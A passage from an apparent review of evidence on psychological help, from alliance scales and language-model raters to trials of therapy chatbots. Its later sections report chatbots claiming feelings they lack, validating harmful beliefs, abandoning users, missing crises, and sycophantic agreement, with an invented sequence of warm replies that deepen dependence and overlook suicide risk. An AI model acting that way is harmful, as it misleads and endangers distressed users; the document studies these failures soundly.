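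This doesn't contradict the 2018 finding that empathy predicts outcome, because a reflection can be wrong, badly timed or mechanical. The 2023 paper describes a session in which a therapist guesses wrongly at how a client criticises herself, misses the signs that she is about to disagree, and causes a small rift. A count of reflections would treat that guess the same as a perfect reflection. The whole exchange seems to be what matters: the client hints at a feeling, the therapist offers an understanding of it, the client confirms or corrects it, and the therapist adjusts.

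Therapists may also use more reflections when a client is struggling, which could hide any benefit, as can happen with exposure exercises. So the meta-analysis doesn't show that reflections are useless, but it does show that a standard shouldn't reward how many are used, especially for software that can produce one in every reply.

### How raters score a helper

The simplest way to rate the relationship is to ask the client. The short form of the Working Alliance Inventory, one of the most widely used questionnaires, has 12 items, four each on goals, tasks and the bond. Clients answer from 1 (seldom) to 5 (always). A typical alliance item is "My therapist and I respect each other". Such questionnaires are quick, but they don't all measure the same thing. Flückiger and colleagues counted 39 alliance measures in the studies they reviewed, and even the best established ones share less than half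 their variance.

Helpers are poor judges of their own alliances with clients. In Anderson's trial, helpers with clinical training reported faster improvement in their alliances than untrained helpers did, but clients' ratings showed no such difference.

Outside observers can score recordings instead. Over the past 20 years, they have most often used codes from motivational interviewing, a style of counselling that helps people find their own reasons to change. Coders separate simple reflections, which restate what the client said, from complex ones, which add a guess at the meaning. They also note whether a reflection is about a reason to change or a reason not to. If the man on the train says that he hates being driven to work but can't face the platform, a counsellor could reflect either half. Elliott and colleagues found weak evidence that reflecting the wish to change helps more.

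One of these systems, the MITI, combines counts with an overall empathy rating from 1 to 5. Its manual suggests that a good counsellor offers two reflections for every question. That target is based on expert opinion, and the 2023 meta-analysis is a reason not to treat it as a measure of quality.

Trainers use the ENACT scale to rate lay helpers as they talk to an actor who plays a client. Brandon Kohrt and colleagues developed the scale in Nepal and published it in 2015, after sorting through 1,081 items from 56 existing tools with the help of Nepali therapists. The World Health Organization and UNICEF now offer a 15-item version on EQUIP, a free online platform for training and assessing helpers. Each item has four levels. The table illustrates them for the item on empathy, warmth and genuineness, using invented replies to the young woman's remark that nobody would miss her.

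| Level | What the rater observes | Invented reply |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Any harmful behaviour, such as dismissing or criticising her concern | "Don't be silly, of course they would." |
| 2 | No harmful behaviour, but some basic skills are missing | "I see. And how are you sleeping?" |
| 3 | All the basic skills | "That sounds very lonely. When did you start to feel that way?" |
| 4 | All the basic skills and some advanced ones | "It sounds as if you've stopped feeling that you matter to anyone. Is that right?" |

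Raters score the whole role-play, not one reply. A single harmful behaviour puts the helper at level 1 for that item, however warm the rest of the conversation was, because an average would hide the failure. ENACT also has a separate item for assessing the risk of harm, so a helper who gave the level 4 reply but never asked about suicide would still score badly on that item.

### Do raters agree?

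Researchers usually measure agreement between raters with the intraclass correlation, or ICC. It estimates how much of the variation in scores comes from real differences between helpers or sessions, rather than from differences between raters and random error. An ICC of 1 means perfect agreement. Anderson's two clinicians reached 0.80 on the film test.

For ENACT, Kohrt and colleagues reported 0.88 for experts and 0.67 for non-specialists. But these figures describe the average score of seven experts and of three non-specialists, and averaging cancels out individual quirks. If *R* is the ICC for the average of *k* raters, the ICC for one rater is

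*R* / (*k* − (*k* − 1)*R*).

That gives a reliability of 0.88 / (7 − 5.28) ≈ 0.51 for a single expert and 0.67 / (3 − 1.34) ≈ 0.40 for a single non-specialist. With one rater, about half or more of the variation in scores would be noise. One rater's score may be good enough to show a trainee what to practise, but not to decide who is allowed to work.

Agreement between raters also doesn't show that a scale measures something that helps clients. Two raters could agree perfectly on the number of reflections and learn almost nothing about who will recover. When Kohrt and colleagues published ENACT, they left later research to test whether its scores predict clients' outcomes.

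### Language models as raters

Human rating is slow, so most services rate few of their sessions, if any. In *Modeling of Therapist-Client Dynamics in Psychotherapy Using LLM-Based Assessments*, Chen, Swartz and colleagues (2026) had language models score transcripts of 1,610 sessions between human therapists and 37 clients. The models scored each therapist reply as 0 (absent), 1 (weak) or 2 (strong) on behaviours such as exploration, which means asking questions to understand the client. Requiring the models to cite specific cues in the conversation before scoring made their scores more consistent, and simplifying the definitions of the behaviours reduced noise more than elaborating them did.

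The researchers compared the scores with those of 27 trained students who had studied psychology or counselling. The ICC was 0.81 for rapport and between 0.60 and 0.75 for the components of empathy. Six models from three companies reached between 0.71 and 0.80 overall, although some cost about ten times as much as others. GPT-4o-mini was weaker on emotions, with ICCs below 0.50 for fear, anxiety and depression. On most measures, a model can apply a written scale roughly as a trained student would. This doesn't show that it would agree with experienced clinicians or with the clients.

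Clients talked more openly about themselves after replies that the model scored as more empathic or exploratory, but the associations were small (β = 0.086 for each). Rapport in the previous session didn't predict how much they disclosed. Empathy may not have caused clients to open up, and the study didn't follow them to see whether they recovered.

Predicting what clients think of the alliance is harder. In *CARE*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) used 793 text-based sessions from a Chinese counselling platform. Clients filled in the short Working Alliance Inventory after the sessions. The counsellors' own ratings correlated with their clients' at 0.30 for goals, 0.30 for tasks and only 0.22 for the bond. Ratings by GPT-4o, which is now long out of date, correlated at 0.43, 0.48 and 0.37, based on the transcripts alone. A smaller model that Li and colleagues trained on clients' scores and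 experts' explanations of them had correlations over 70% higher than the counsellors'.

So a model that has only read the conversation can judge the alliance better than the counsellor who took part in it. But predictions can correlate well with clients' ratings and still all be too high or too low. For agreement on goals, GPT-4o's average squared error was 2.03 on the five-point scale, worse than the counsellors' 1.36. Giving every session the average score would have produced an error of about 1.04, the square of the ratings' standard deviation of 1.02. GPT-4o's scores could help a supervisor choose which sessions to review first, but they aren't accurate enough for a regulator to set a pass mark.

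## Do these findings hold when the helper is an AI?

Most of the research so far concerns human helpers, and it may not apply to AI. Several recent trials of AI helpers are relevant to the dispute over whether credentials, techniques or the relationship make help work, because they changed one thing, such as who wrote the feedback or whether a chatbot delivered the exercises, and kept much of the rest the same.

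### Changing who writes the feedback

Hlynsson, Andersson and Carlbring (2026), in *AI-generated vs. human therapist feedback in internet-based CBT for social anxiety disorder*, randomly assigned 263 adults in Sweden to six groups of about 44. Five groups worked through the same nine-week online CBT programme, which included exposure to feared social situations, and the sixth waited. Four of the five also got written feedback on their homework about once a week:

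- A human wrote it, and the researchers said so.
- A human wrote it, but the researchers said it came from an AI.
- An AI wrote it, and the researchers said so.
- An AI wrote it, but the researchers said it came from a human.

This experiment comes close to testing whether help depends on what the helper does or on who the client thinks the helper is. It required the researchers to deceive half of the people who got feedback, all of whom had agreed beforehand that they might be misled.

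The main outcome was the score on a social anxiety questionnaire that runs from 0 to 68. The researchers set a non-inferiority margin of 0.30 standard deviations, or about 3.32 points. Average scores fell from about 40 into the twenties with both AI and human feedback. The researchers estimated that people with AI feedback finished 1.15 points worse than people with human feedback, with a 95% interval from 3.62 points better to 5.91 points worse. Because a deficit of 5.91 points exceeds the margin, they couldn't conclude that the AI was non-inferior, and because the interval includes zero, they couldn't conclude that it was worse either. They estimated a 79% chance that the true difference is within 3.32 points in either direction, a 17% chance that AI feedback is worse by more than that, and a 4% chance that it is better by more than that.

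The trial stopped early, well short of the planned 480 people, and only 96 of the 176 who got feedback completed the final questionnaire. But 480 people might not have been enough. About 320 of them would have received feedback, and with the same dropout rate the standard error would have fallen from 2.41 to

2.41 × √(176/320) ≈ 1.79.

The same 1.15-point difference would then have had an upper limit of about 4.7, still outside the margin.

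A bigger problem is that feedback of any kind made no detectable difference. People who worked through the programme alone averaged 24.4 at the end, compared with 26.2 for people who got feedback. If human feedback added nothing to the programme, AI feedback could match it without being helpful. Feedback may still help somewhat, since the interval around this comparison is wide, partly because only 20 of the 44 people in the self-help group gave final scores. The programme itself clearly helped, since people who received it finished 13.6 points better than those who waited. This fits the view that techniques make help work, as the programme was built on exposure, but the improvement could also come from the hope and believable explanation that a structured programme gives people.

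The trial is a poor test of credentials. Ten of the 13 human therapists were psychology students in their last term of clinical training, and only three had a licence. A licensed psychologist read every AI message before it went out, so the AI groups had a kind of professional oversight that the students' clients may not have had, although the psychologist changed none of the messages.

That is reassuring, but 88 people with nine messages each would have received at most 792. Even if none of those messages contained a serious mistake, the true rate could be as high as one in 264 by the 3/*n* rule. A reviewer who has approved several hundred good drafts may also read the next one less carefully.

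Hlynsson and colleagues had no specific grant for the trial, but Carlbring has received fees from OpenAI, whose models wrote the AI feedback. The researchers registered the trial publicly only in April 2026, the month recruitment ended, which makes it harder for outsiders to confirm that they set the margin in advance.

### Believing that a human wrote it

Before treatment, 74% of the people screened for the Swedish trial thought the programme would be more credible with human feedback, and 14% thought it would be more credible with AI feedback. Yet telling participants that an AI, rather than a human, wrote their feedback made no detectable difference to the results. Those told it was an AI finished 0.7 points better, with an interval of nearly 5 points either way, and the two groups' ratings of the alliance didn't differ significantly.

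This is surprising, because beliefs about a treatment can matter a great deal in social anxiety. Hlynsson and colleagues cite a trial in which everyone took the same antidepressant, but researchers told some patients it was an active placebo. Those patients responded less than a third as often as patients who knew what they were taking.

One explanation is that the deception only half worked. After treatment, participants rated who they thought had written their feedback, from 0 (certainly an AI) to 100 (certainly a human). The averages were:

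| | Told it was a human | Told it was an AI |
|---|---|---|
| A human wrote it | 58 | 30 |
| An AI wrote it | 35 | 22 |

Most people who got AI feedback under a human label suspected it came from an AI. The trial therefore compared people with stronger and weaker suspicions, which is a much milder test than comparing people who were sure the author was human with people who were sure it was an AI. Recruitment also mentioned AI, which may have put off the people who would mind most. The author may also hardly matter when the help is a weekly comment on homework. Someone who writes at midnight that nobody would miss her may care much more about whether a person is reading.

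Knowing the source of a reply changes how people rate it. In studies that Hlynsson and colleagues summarise, members of the public who didn't know the source rated ChatGPT's answers to everyday mental health problems at least as authentic, professional and practical as human answers. When researchers revealed the source, ratings of the human answers rose and ratings of the AI answers hardly changed. People seem to favour answers they know are human more than they mark down answers they know are from an AI.

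Professionals are not much better than the public at guessing the source. In one study, therapists who read transcripts identified the AI conversations only 53.9% of the time, which is close to chance. Like the panel in *When ELIZA meets therapists*, these raters judged text they had no stake in. Blind ratings are good evidence that a model can write what a competent therapist might write, but they are weak evidence about outcomes, because the Swedish participants' prior opinions of AI feedback did not predict how they would do with it.

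A human helper can also work with an AI. In a randomised trial of text-based peer support, raters judged conversations 19.6% more empathic when the human supporters did so. The volunteer on the young woman's listening line could use such a tool, and she would still have a person listening to her.

### Does the technique matter when a chatbot delivers it?

*Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot* (Kuta, Novak and colleagues, 2026) compared ChatGPT with ChatMind, a purpose-built chatbot that uses solution-focused therapy. In this therapy, the helper asks what the client wants to change and guides them towards a small first step. The researchers assigned 44 people to ChatMind, 60 to ChatGPT and 43 to no treatment, and asked both chatbot groups to have nine conversations over three weeks.

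Scores on the PHQ-9 depression questionnaire fell by 2.67 points more with ChatMind than with no treatment, and by 2.47 points more with ChatGPT. The two chatbots differed by about 0.2 points (*d* = 0.03). Neither did significantly better than no treatment on anxiety, well-being or a second depression scale.

The interval around the difference between the chatbots runs from 0.46 standard deviations in ChatMind's favour to 0.39 in ChatGPT's. The trial had 104 chatbot users, far fewer than the 548 people Cuijpers and colleagues think such a comparison needs. The researchers, who describe the study as a pilot, based their sample size on a very large effect, *d* = 1.24, about twice what trained lay helpers achieved against control groups in poorer countries.

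Dropout makes the result even harder to interpret. Only 39% of the ChatMind group completed all nine sessions, compared with 62% of the ChatGPT group. ChatMind users needed a promotional code to get access, and some may have found its fixed format repetitive. According to the paper's text, 92 of the 147 participants completed the final survey, but according to a table, only 71 didn't drop out. The researchers also recruited partly through a well-being app owned by ChatMind's parent company, so some participants may already have liked such products.

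A larger trial with the same design still wouldn't compare technique with no technique. The researchers asked the ChatGPT group to treat it as a therapy chatbot, and ChatGPT can suggest a small first step without special instructions. Nobody rated the conversations, so we don't know how much they differed between groups.

*Increasing engagement with cognitive-behavioral therapy (CBT) using generative AI* (McFadyen, Habicht and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial in which Limbic, the London company in the FDA's pilot, compared two ways of delivering the same CBT lessons and exercises. Limbic gave its chatbot app to 322 American adults with symptoms of anxiety or depression and a digital workbook to another 209. Over six weeks, the app group opened their material 2.4 times as often and spent 3.8 times as long with it, but anxiety and depression fell by similar amounts in both groups.

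People who used the app's guided sessions, its closest imitation of therapy, had larger falls in anxiety, but they chose those sessions themselves and may have been more motivated to begin with. The overall result is more believable than most company research because it disappointed the company's researchers, who had predicted that the app would reduce symptoms more.

Limbic's trial and the Swedish self-help group both suggest that when people already have a well-designed programme of exercises, talking to a person or an AI about it does little to improve average symptom scores over six to nine weeks. This favours technique over relationship, but Limbic's trial had no untreated group, so it is possible that neither the app nor the workbook had any effect.

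*The effectiveness of AI-based cognitive behavioral therapy chatbots for anxiety and depression* (Yuan, Dong and colleagues, 2026) pooled ten trials of CBT chatbots with 1,301 participants. Compared with books, waiting lists or usual care, the chatbots reduced depression by 0.40 standard deviations (interval 0.17 to 0.62). They reduced anxiety by only 0.03 standard deviations, an effect that could easily be due to chance.

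The effect on depression varied widely around the average. Yuan and colleagues calculated a prediction interval, the range in which the true effect in a new, similar setting would probably fall. It ran from a benefit of 1.09 to a harm of 0.30. They rated the certainty of the evidence as low. Eight of the ten chatbots used prewritten replies, so these trials are weak evidence about language models, which compose a new reply each time.

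The result for anxiety fits the technique view, because only one of the ten chatbots used exposure. A chatbot that discusses the man's fear of trains but never gets him to ride one would leave out the part that seems to matter most. Yuan and colleagues suggest this explanation, but it is only a guess. *Efficacy of artificial intelligence-driven conversational agents (chatbots) for mental health promotion*, a meta-analysis of trials with university students, did find an effect of 0.44 on anxiety in four comparisons with inactive or low-intensity controls.

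Chatbots could eventually provide a cleaner test of techniques than human therapists can. A therapist who delivers two treatments usually believes in one more, whereas a developer can give the same model two sets of instructions and keep its tone the same. Hlynsson and colleagues mention their own trial comparing psychodynamic therapy with CBT for social anxiety, both delivered entirely by AI. Both treatments brought moderate improvement.

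### Chatbots against human therapists

The largest of these trials, *Efficacy of a Conversational AI Agent for Psychiatric Symptoms* (Shoshani, Gurfinkel and colleagues, April 2026), randomly assigned 995 distressed university students in Israel to 12 weeks of a chatbot called Kai, weekly group therapy or a waiting list. By the end, Kai's users had improved by 2.17 points more than the therapy groups on the GAD-7, an anxiety questionnaire scored from 0 to 21. Kai reduced depression by 1.99 points more than waiting did, but ConsultantLive's *Conversational AI for Anxiety Matches Group Therapy Outcomes, With Anat Shoshani, PhD* describes its effect on depression as similar to that of group therapy. Symptoms of post-traumatic stress didn't differ between the three groups.

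It would be easy to conclude that a chatbot beat human therapists at treating anxiety. A second paper by Shoshani, Gurfinkel and colleagues (2026), *Attachment, loneliness, and social support as moderators*, seems to cover most of the same students and gives the scores behind the comparison:

| Group | Anxiety before | Anxiety after 12 weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Kai | 7.22 | 6.31 |
| Group therapy | 7.47 | 8.65 |
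| Waiting list | 7.50 | 8.66 |

Group therapy didn't help with anxiety, so Kai's advantage over it is weak evidence that Kai is effective. Students who attended group therapy got worse by as much as those who waited. Kai's users improved by less than a point, and more than half of the gap between them and the other groups came from the other groups getting worse.

The treatment was also unusual. A licensed psychologist led groups of about 20 students in 90-minute sessions, which would give each student four and a half minutes to talk if they shared the time equally. Kai's users spent 82 minutes a week on conversations about their own problems. The trial is good evidence that individual help from this chatbot was better for anxiety than treatment in a large group, but it doesn't show how Kai would compare with the psychologist the young woman is waiting to see one-on-one.

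Licensed clinicians also reviewed conversations that the software flagged as risky, and they could contact the student. EurekAlert! describes a human support team that was on call at all hours.

Therabot has had the most enthusiastic press. Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025) quotes Nicholas Jacobson, whose team built it, calling its results comparable to those of "gold-standard cognitive therapy". But the trial compared Therabot with a waiting list, so Jacobson was comparing his results with those of other studies, which had different patients. Fierce Healthcare's *Gen AI chatbot effectively treats depression, anxiety, eating disorders* reports that symptoms improved by 51% for depression, 31% for generalised anxiety and 19% for eating disorders. Those figures measure change from the start of the trial to the end, so they include any improvement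 that would have happened without Therabot. Clinicians also monitored Therabot's responses during the trial.

A London trial came closest to the young woman's situation. *Real-World Testing of an Artificial Intelligence Conversational Agent as an Early Intervention* describes offering Wysa to people who were waiting for therapy from the National Health Service. Researchers screened 2,161 patients, but only 99 agreed to take part, 76 entered the trial and 30 of those were lost before the end. Depression scores changed by an average of 2.6 points over 12 weeks, with or without Wysa. With 46 people left, the interval around the difference between the groups is roughly three points either way, so Wysa may have helped noticeably or made things worse. The low uptake also matters, because a chatbot can't shorten the wait for people who don't want to use it.

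None of these trials compares a chatbot with individual therapy from a qualified therapist.

### What a chatbot's alliance score means

Users tend to rate their alliance with a chatbot about as highly as clients rate theirs with a therapist. *Evaluating the Therapeutic Alliance With a Free-Text CBT Conversational Agent (Wysa)* (Beatty, Malik and colleagues, 2022) found an average score of 3.64 out of 5 among 1,205 people who had installed Wysa within the previous five days. *Artificial intelligence in mental health care*, a review of reviews, reports typical chatbot scores of 3.36 overall and 3.80 for the bond alone, and describes these as close to those for CBT with a human. Dartmouth makes the same comparison for Therabot. The human helpers in SUMMIT scored a little higher, at about 4.2 for nurses and midwives and 4.1 for specialists.

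These numbers are hard to compare. People who dislike a chatbot can delete it before they see the questionnaire, whereas people who dislike a therapist may stay for a few sessions out of politeness and give a low score. In the Wysa study, only 226 people filled in the questionnaire again three days later.

The questions may also mean something different when they are about a chatbot. A user can sensibly say whether a chatbot works towards what she wants, but her answers about the bond are harder to interpret. If she agrees that she and Wysa respect each other, she may mean only that Wysa was polite.

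*Evidence of Human-Level Bonds Established With a Digital Conversational Agent* (Darcy, Daniels and colleagues, 2021) makes the boldest claim, that users' bonds with the chatbot Woebot reached human levels. Woebot's maker employed all five researchers. Woebot's replies were prewritten, so if the claim is right, a high score on the bond questionnaire doesn't require a helper that understands the particular person. People who think the relationship works through what clients perceive can accept this, but those who think it requires two parties will conclude that the questionnaire measures the wrong thing.

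It matters more whether the scores predict improvement. *Generative AI Purpose-built for Social and Mental Health* (Hull, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) followed 299 users of Ash, the app from Hull's company, Slingshot AI. Alliance in the second week explained 9% of the variance in depression in the sixth week and 11% for anxiety, close to the 8% that Flückiger and colleagues found with human therapists. In the Swedish trial, people with a better alliance also tended to have less anxiety in the next phase of treatment, while anxiety didn't predict later alliance. That result is fragile, since it comes from 86 people, about half of whom presumably had a human helper, and the researchers say it wouldn't survive a correction for the number of tests they ran.

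The Kai trial seems to show a much stronger link, but this depends on how one reads it. Its abstract gives 0.58 as the strength of the association between alliance and improvement. ReachMD's *Conversational AI Agent Eases Psychiatric Symptoms In Randomized Trial* (2026) reports that 0.58 was the link between how much students used Kai and how much they improved, and that alliance was linked to use at 0.31. The path from alliance through use to improvement is then

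0.31 × 0.58 ≈ 0.18,

which matches the indirect effect that ReachMD reports. Students who liked Kai used it more, and students who used it more improved more, but those who were already feeling better may have found it easier to keep going.

Ash's transcripts suggest another reason for caution. A classifier found empathic validation in 97% of the conversation segments it examined and behavioural activation in 32%, yet Hull and colleagues classed 57% of the users as non-responders. If nearly everyone gets validation, it can't explain why some people improve and others don't. Validation could still be necessary for improvement, and the study had no control group to show how many users would have recovered anyway.

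Chatbots would also make it easier to test the effect of warmth by experiment. Researchers could have two versions of the same model deliver the same CBT exercises, one in a warm style and the other in a businesslike one, and compare users' symptoms two months later. This would be a more direct test of whether relational behaviour causes improvement than any of the studies of human therapists.

### One model, many clients

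Trials of human therapy usually include several therapists, so their strengths and weaknesses partly cancel out. In the Swedish trial, the human feedback came from 13 people, but the AI feedback came from one model at a time, which makes the AI part more like a trial of a single therapist. If chatbots differ from each other as much as therapists do, with a standard deviation of about 0.24, one chatbot's results could easily be 0.48 better or worse than the average chatbot's. Recruiting more users wouldn't reduce this uncertainty. A good result for Therabot is therefore much weaker evidence about ChatGPT than about Therabot.

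Sharing one helper also changes how mistakes spread. Suppose any given helper has a 10% chance of mishandling a client's remark that nobody would miss them. Among 1,000 therapists with 100 clients each, about 100 would mishandle it, and they would have about 10,000 clients between them. If one model serves all 100,000 clients, there is a 90% chance that none of them has such a helper and a 10% chance that all of them do. The expected number is the same, but the bad outcome with one model involves ten times as many clients. However, the developer can correct the model's mistake for everyone at once, whereas retraining 100 therapists would take much longer.

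### A helper that changes

The Swedish researchers switched to a newer OpenAI model, GPT-5.1, after the first weeks of their trial. Kuta and colleagues collected their data between November 2024 and February 2025, when ChatGPT's free users got GPT-4o until they reached a limit and a smaller model after that. By the time their paper appeared in April 2026, ChatGPT users would have been talking to a different model.

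In the study that followed therapists over the years, their results hardly changed, but a chatbot can change overnight without its users knowing. Newer models are probably more capable, so old trials may underestimate what chatbots can now do, but greater capability doesn't guarantee better behaviour towards someone in distress. Large changes needn't be disruptive. Woebot Health tested the introduction of generative AI in a trial and found that it maintained users' experience and their relationship with the product (Campellone, 2025).

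### A helper that is always there

The specialists and non-specialists in SUMMIT offered six to eight sessions, while Kai was available at any hour for 12 weeks. Kai's loneliest users spent about 124 minutes a week with it, twice as long as its least lonely users, and their anxiety also fell more. Shoshani and colleagues suggest that chatbots may suit lonely people particularly well, but warn that some may come to rely on them and avoid human company. The three-month follow-up was too short to show whether this happens.

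Most people seem more likely to drift away than to become dependent. Between six months and a year after starting, the typical Ash user sent no messages in an average week. The mean was 14 messages because a few people sent a great many. An average outcome would reveal little about these heavy users, who would be the ones to worry about.

Constant availability can also interfere with exposure. If the man on the train sees a therapist on Thursdays, the therapist can't accompany him on Monday morning, and this limitation is useful because he has to manage the journey alone.

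### A helper without a supervisor

Experts reviewed the work of the lay helpers who did well in trials, and of most of the chatbots. A psychologist read the Swedish messages, and clinicians monitored Therabot and reviewed Kai's flagged conversations. Ordinary ChatGPT users have no expert reviewing their conversations.

Reviewing every conversation would be impractical. If 10% of US adults, or roughly 26 million people, each had one supportive conversation a week and each review took five minutes, the work would require about 54,000 full-time reviewers. Software can select which conversations to review. Ash's filters flagged 76 of 7,493 sessions, or 1%, as possible crises. At that rate, about 540 reviewers would be enough to check the flagged conversations.

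But the reviewers would then see only what the software flagged. A check of 1,200 randomly chosen Ash sessions found no crisis that the filters had missed. By the 3/*n* rule, the filters could still have missed as many as one session in 400, or about 19 in the whole study, compared with the 76 they caught.

Researchers also screen the people who take part in trials. The Swedish researchers excluded people with severe depression or a significant risk of suicide. Kai's trial excluded students who were acutely suicidal or psychotic, Limbic's excluded people who said they might harm themselves, and Ash's study excluded people with active suicidal thoughts. The young woman, who scored 14 on the PHQ-9 and thought nobody would miss her, might have qualified for some of these trials. If she had started to think about how to end her life, the researchers would have turned her away, but she could still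 have used ChatGPT.

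## Is an empathic AI helper also a safe one?

ChatGPT would probably answer the young woman kindly, and clients of kind human helpers tend to do better. But kindness that helps most people may not protect the few who are in danger, and a chatbot can be kind in ways that make things worse.

### How often people get worse in therapy

Human therapy isn't harmless either. *In the Absence of Effects* estimates that about 5–10% of people in treatment for depression or anxiety deteriorate, though they are less likely to do so than people on a waiting list. *Doing no harm in mindfulness-based programs* puts the rate at 3–10% and cites a sample of over 6,000 American clients, of whom 8.2% got reliably worse. For people with substance use disorders, the rate is 7–15%, according to *No pain, no gain revisited*.

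Therapy doesn't cause all of this, since some clients would have got worse anyway. Suppose 12 out of 100 depressed people would deteriorate without help. If therapy prevents this for six of them but makes two others worse, eight of the 100 end up worse. The therapy is protective on balance, but it still harmed two people.

Therapists are less likely than their clients to recognise that treatment is failing, according to *The Difficult Task of Assessing and Interpreting Treatment Deterioration*. *Negative effects in psychotherapy* cites evidence that monitoring clients between sessions cut the deterioration rate from 23.2% to 15.2%, and to 8.5% when therapists also got tools for solving the problems they found. The starting rate was probably so high because these clients were already doing badly.

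Researchers know less about which behaviours cause harm. Strauss, Gawlytta and colleagues (2021), in *Negative effects of psychotherapy*, asked clients about malpractice, but their representative sample of 5,562 Germans included only 244 people who had been in therapy in the past six years. Even if none of the 244 had experienced a particular kind of misconduct, it could still affect one client in 81. There is better evidence about early endings and strained relationships. Morrin (2026), in *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination*, cites research in which clients did worse when therapy ended too early and better when they and their therapist repaired a strained relationship.

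Comparable figures for chatbots are hard to find. *Evaluating safeguarding in multi-turn conversations with AI assistants* (Peart, Hafner and Rocher, 2026) cites a British poll from late 2025 in which 66% of people who used chatbots for their mental health found them beneficial. But 11% said they had received harmful information about suicide, and 9% said a chatbot had triggered thoughts of suicide or self-harm. That 9% can't be compared directly with the 5–10% for therapy, because it relies on users remembering harm and attributing it to the chatbot, while the therapy figure is based on changes in questionnaire scores, whatever their cause.

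### Fifteen risks

In *How LLM Counselors Violate Ethical Standards in Mental Health Practice*, Iftikhar, Xiao and colleagues at Brown University looked directly for harmful behaviour. For 18 months from May 2023, they followed seven peer counsellors trained in CBT techniques. The counsellors wrote instructions telling language models to act as CBT counsellors, held 110 self-counselling sessions with the models, and met as a group 60 times to discuss what went wrong. The models were OpenAI's GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, Meta's Llama 3.1 and 3.2, and two versions of Anthropic's Claude 3.

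Three licensed psychologists then examined 27 simulated sessions. To avoid putting real clients at risk, the researchers took public transcripts of human peer counselling and had a model write its own replies to what the clients had said. From both sources they drew up a list of 15 risks in five groups:

| Group | Risks |
|---|---|
| Poor fit to the person | Applying one method rigidly; dismissing the person's experience |
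| Poor collaboration | Talking too much; imposing solutions; validating unhealthy beliefs; wrongly blaming users for their problems |
| Deceptive empathy | Claiming to understand or feel; posing as a companion |
| Discrimination | Gender, cultural and religious bias |
| Poor safety | Relying on users to spot mistakes; mishandling crises; not recognising its own limits; abandoning the user |

In one simulated session, a client felt that her father wished she had never been born and that she was a burden. The chatbot called this "a very significant pain", repeated the idea back to her and said it was a heavy burden to bear. The psychologists thought this reply had made things worse by reinforcing the belief instead of challenging it. But the reply is a fair example of a reflection, and a client who doesn't feel heard may not listen to a challenge. The chatbot's mistake was failing to challenge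 the belief afterwards.

"Deceptive empathy" refers to phrases such as "I see you" and "I understand", which the practitioners considered misleading because no one is there to see or understand. One chatbot wrote "Oh, dear friend. I see you" to a client who had lost her mother. The objection is to dishonesty, so it would apply even if the client felt better afterwards. A developer could address much of it by changing the wording, since a chatbot can write "that sounds lonely" without claiming to feel anything.

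Making chatbots colder wouldn't solve the problem. When another client said that days like this were lonely and depressing, the chatbot apologised, said it couldn't give the help they needed and suggested talking to a professional or someone they trusted. One psychologist called this abandonment and said the chatbot should have offered a crisis line "with empathy and compassion".

The list is a useful guide to what can go wrong, but Iftikhar and colleagues didn't measure how often each problem occurred or whether human counsellors would have avoided it. The models are also long out of date. Iftikhar acknowledges in Brown University's *New study* (2025) that human therapists are susceptible to the same risks, and says the main difference is accountability.

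### Equal empathy, unequal safety

When OpenAI announced in early 2026 that it was retiring GPT-4o, thousands of users complained that newer models had lost its empathy. Keeman and Keeman (2026), in *Empathy Is Not What Changed*, sent identical scripted messages to GPT-4o and two later models. They wrote 14 conversations of ten messages each, with characters such as a lonely retiree and a 17-year-old who self-harms, and ran each one five times per model. That produced 2,100 replies, scored from 1 to 10:

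| Model | Empathy | Recognising a crisis | Avoiding unsafe advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 8.73 | 8.41 | 9.70 |
| o4-mini | 8.80 | 8.93 | 9.39 |
| GPT-5-mini | 8.83 | 9.20 | 9.28 |

The differences in empathy could easily be due to chance. The newer models recognised crises better but were more willing to give advice that should come from a professional.

The average scores don't show how poorly a model did at its worst moments. While the 17-year-old was first disclosing the self-harm, GPT-4o's score for recognising a crisis fell to 3.6, whereas GPT-5-mini's never dropped below 7.8. GPT-4o's score rose again once the danger was obvious, so its average for that conversation was 6.76.

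These scores call for some caution because a language model produced all of them, on a commercial platform owned by Michael Keeman's company, and no clinicians rated the replies for comparison. Automated judging can be superficial, and Keeman and Keeman cite research in which apologetic wording changed which reply a judge rated safer. Average empathy scores were all close to 9, so the scale may also have been too coarse to detect whatever admirers missed about GPT-4o.

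A lower score for advice isn't always bad for the user, either. GPT-5-mini scored much lower than GPT-4o on this measure in a conversation about panic attacks (7.64 versus 9.68). A chatbot that helped the man on the train plan his first ride might lose points for overstepping, while one that told him to see a professional would not.

If the crisis scores are roughly right, though, equally empathic models can differ greatly in whether they detect danger. Similarly, the volunteers on American crisis lines could comfort callers without checking whether they were suicidal.

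### Four kind replies

Chatbots can also do harm by agreeing too much. Peart and colleagues cite a study in which 11 widely used models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did, even when users described deceiving or manipulating someone. Several such replies in a row can do damage even if a single one might do little.

Suppose the young woman tells a chatbot on Monday that a friend has cancelled dinner and probably doesn't want to see her. It replies, "That hurts, especially when you were looking forward to it. You deserve friends who turn up." On Wednesday she says that the friend keeps texting but answering feels exhausting. The chatbot writes, "It makes sense to protect your energy. You don't owe anyone a reply." On Friday she tells it that nobody else understands her, and it answers, "I'm so glad you feel understood here. I'm around whenever you need me." At 3 a.m. on Sunday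 she writes that she has given up on people and that nobody has noticed. It replies, "That sounds so lonely. You don't have to carry this by yourself. I'm here."

A rater who saw any one of these replies would probably rate it as warm. But on Monday the chatbot treated her guess about the friend as a fact. By Wednesday the friend had kept texting, which people don't usually do when they want to avoid someone, but the chatbot encouraged her not to answer. On Friday it accepted the role of her only confidant. On Sunday she came close to saying that nobody would miss her, and it didn't ask whether she was thinking about suicide.

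### Agreement, escalation, withdrawal and dependence

The best evidence on how a chatbot's agreement affects people comes from Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*. They randomly assigned 1,364 American adults to a sycophantic chatbot, a neutral one, one that challenged its users, or no chatbot. The chatbot groups discussed personal dilemmas in 12 sessions over three weeks.

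Users of the sycophantic chatbot felt the most understood. By the end, they were nearly as inclined to take a personal problem to it as to close friends and family. They were slightly less satisfied with their social lives than users of the neutral chatbot (5.51 vs. 5.70 on a seven-point scale, *d* = 0.20), but they spent no less time with other people.

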